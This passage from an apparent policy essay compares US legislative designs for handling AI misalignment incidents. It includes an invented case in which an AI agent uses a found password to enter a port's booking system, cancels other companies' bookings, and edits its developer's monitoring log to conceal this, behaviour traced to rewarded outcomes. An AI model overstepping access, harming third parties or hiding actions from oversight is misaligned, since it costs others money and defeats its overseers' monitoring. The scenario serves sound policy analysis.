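The American nuclear and offshore drilling cases suggest that splitting off an agency changes little if the staff and rules stay the same. An AI agency could avoid part of that problem because no large federal staff does this work yet, but it would still have to recruit from the companies it regulated. The UK AI Security Institute shows that a new body can attract alignment researchers, though it has no power to stop a release. A new American agency with that power might take years to become useful, and models would change a great deal in the meantime.

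### The case for existing agencies and security law

All of these designs assume that misalignment needs special treatment, but there is a good case that it doesn't yet. The worst 2026 incidents were break-ins, which existing agencies know how to handle and which better-isolated tests might have prevented. The guidance on control incidents came out only three months after the Hugging Face disclosure, before Congress had passed anything on the subject. A hastily written statute could keep a poor definition in law for decades, and researchers currently rate the evidence for the most severe dangers as weak.

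American officials have made a broader version of this argument abroad. Sabin reports that in September they urged other G20 governments to take a hands-off approach and avoid rules that could hinder profits. Supporters can add that companies already have strong reasons to prevent such incidents. OpenAI lost research time when it paused training, and victims can sue.

Existing law fits misalignment less well than it fits hacking. The main federal law against hacking applies to people who intentionally enter a computer without authorization, and in a case of misalignment nobody intended the agent to do so. Prosecutors would have to look for another crime to charge. A victim could sue for negligence, which requires only carelessness, but would first have to know about the attack. The legal argument for relying on existing agencies is therefore much stronger if companies also have to report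 incidents.

The existing agencies may well be enough for incidents that start in badly isolated tests. They are less likely to be enough for incidents involving agents in ordinary use, because better isolation would make those agents useless.

### One incident under two designs

An invented case shows how two of the designs would work. A shipping company uses an AI agent from Northgate, a large developer, to book loading times for its trucks at a port. The port is fully booked. The agent finds an old password in an email, uses it to enter the port's booking system and cancels other companies' bookings to make room. It then edits the activity log that Northgate uses to monitor its agents. Northgate notices and switches the agent off. Nobody gets hurt, but the other companies lose $3 million.

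The table follows the case under the Kill Switch Act, which relies on powers triggered by an event, and under the FRONTIER Act, which relies mainly on reports and an outside verifier. The deadlines come from the bills, and the other dates are assumptions.

| | Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Report | By day 15, to Homeland Security | By day 3, to Commerce |
| First response | Day 20: the secretary suspends the model's use in booking systems | Day 10: Commerce orders an extra assessment |
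| Company's reply | Day 22: Northgate asks for reconsideration, but the order stays in force | Day 54: Northgate says what it will change |
| Investigation | CISA checks that Northgate has obeyed | Day 40: the verifier reports that training rewarded completed bookings and tidy logs |
| Decision | Day 27: the secretary upholds the order | Day 61: the verifier judges whether the changes are enough |
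| Model in use meanwhile | Not in booking systems | Yes, if Northgate wishes |

Northgate might dispute both reports. Under the Kill Switch Act, it could say that the agent's goal, getting the trucks loaded, was what the customer intended and that only the method was wrong. That argument would probably fail because of the edited log, since hiding an action from monitoring counts as an incident by itself. Under the FRONTIER Act, Northgate could say that it never lost control because it switched the agent off. Deceiving the developer also counts, but only if it shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe, and Northgate's lawyers would say that canceled truck bookings don't show that.

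If both reports are submitted, Homeland Security acts quickly but learns little. It could subpoena Northgate's training records, but someone at CISA would have to know what to ask for. The bill also has no test for when an order should end. The easiest course is to lift the suspension once the port has changed its passwords and Northgate has blocked this particular route, even though the next version of the model could then do the same thing at an airport.

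The Commerce Department finds out why the agent did it, but it can't make Northgate act on what it learns. An emergency order requires an imminent catastrophic risk, and $3 million is far below the $1 billion threshold. The bill does make Northgate respond to the verifier's recommendations and publish a redacted report, which might embarrass the company into acting. Passing both bills as written wouldn't fully solve this either, because the FRONTIER Act would make its own emergency orders the federal government's only way to restrict a model over an imminent catastrophic risk. That could leave a Homeland Security order unenforceable in the most dangerous cases.

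Congress could combine the useful parts. Homeland Security would suspend the model in booking systems on day 20 and keep it suspended until the verifier had reported on the cause and the department had answered each recommendation in writing. In this example, the suspension would last about six weeks. Northgate's customers would object, with some reason if the cause turned out to be trivial, so the rule would need a deadline for the verifier and a quick way to end a mistaken suspension.
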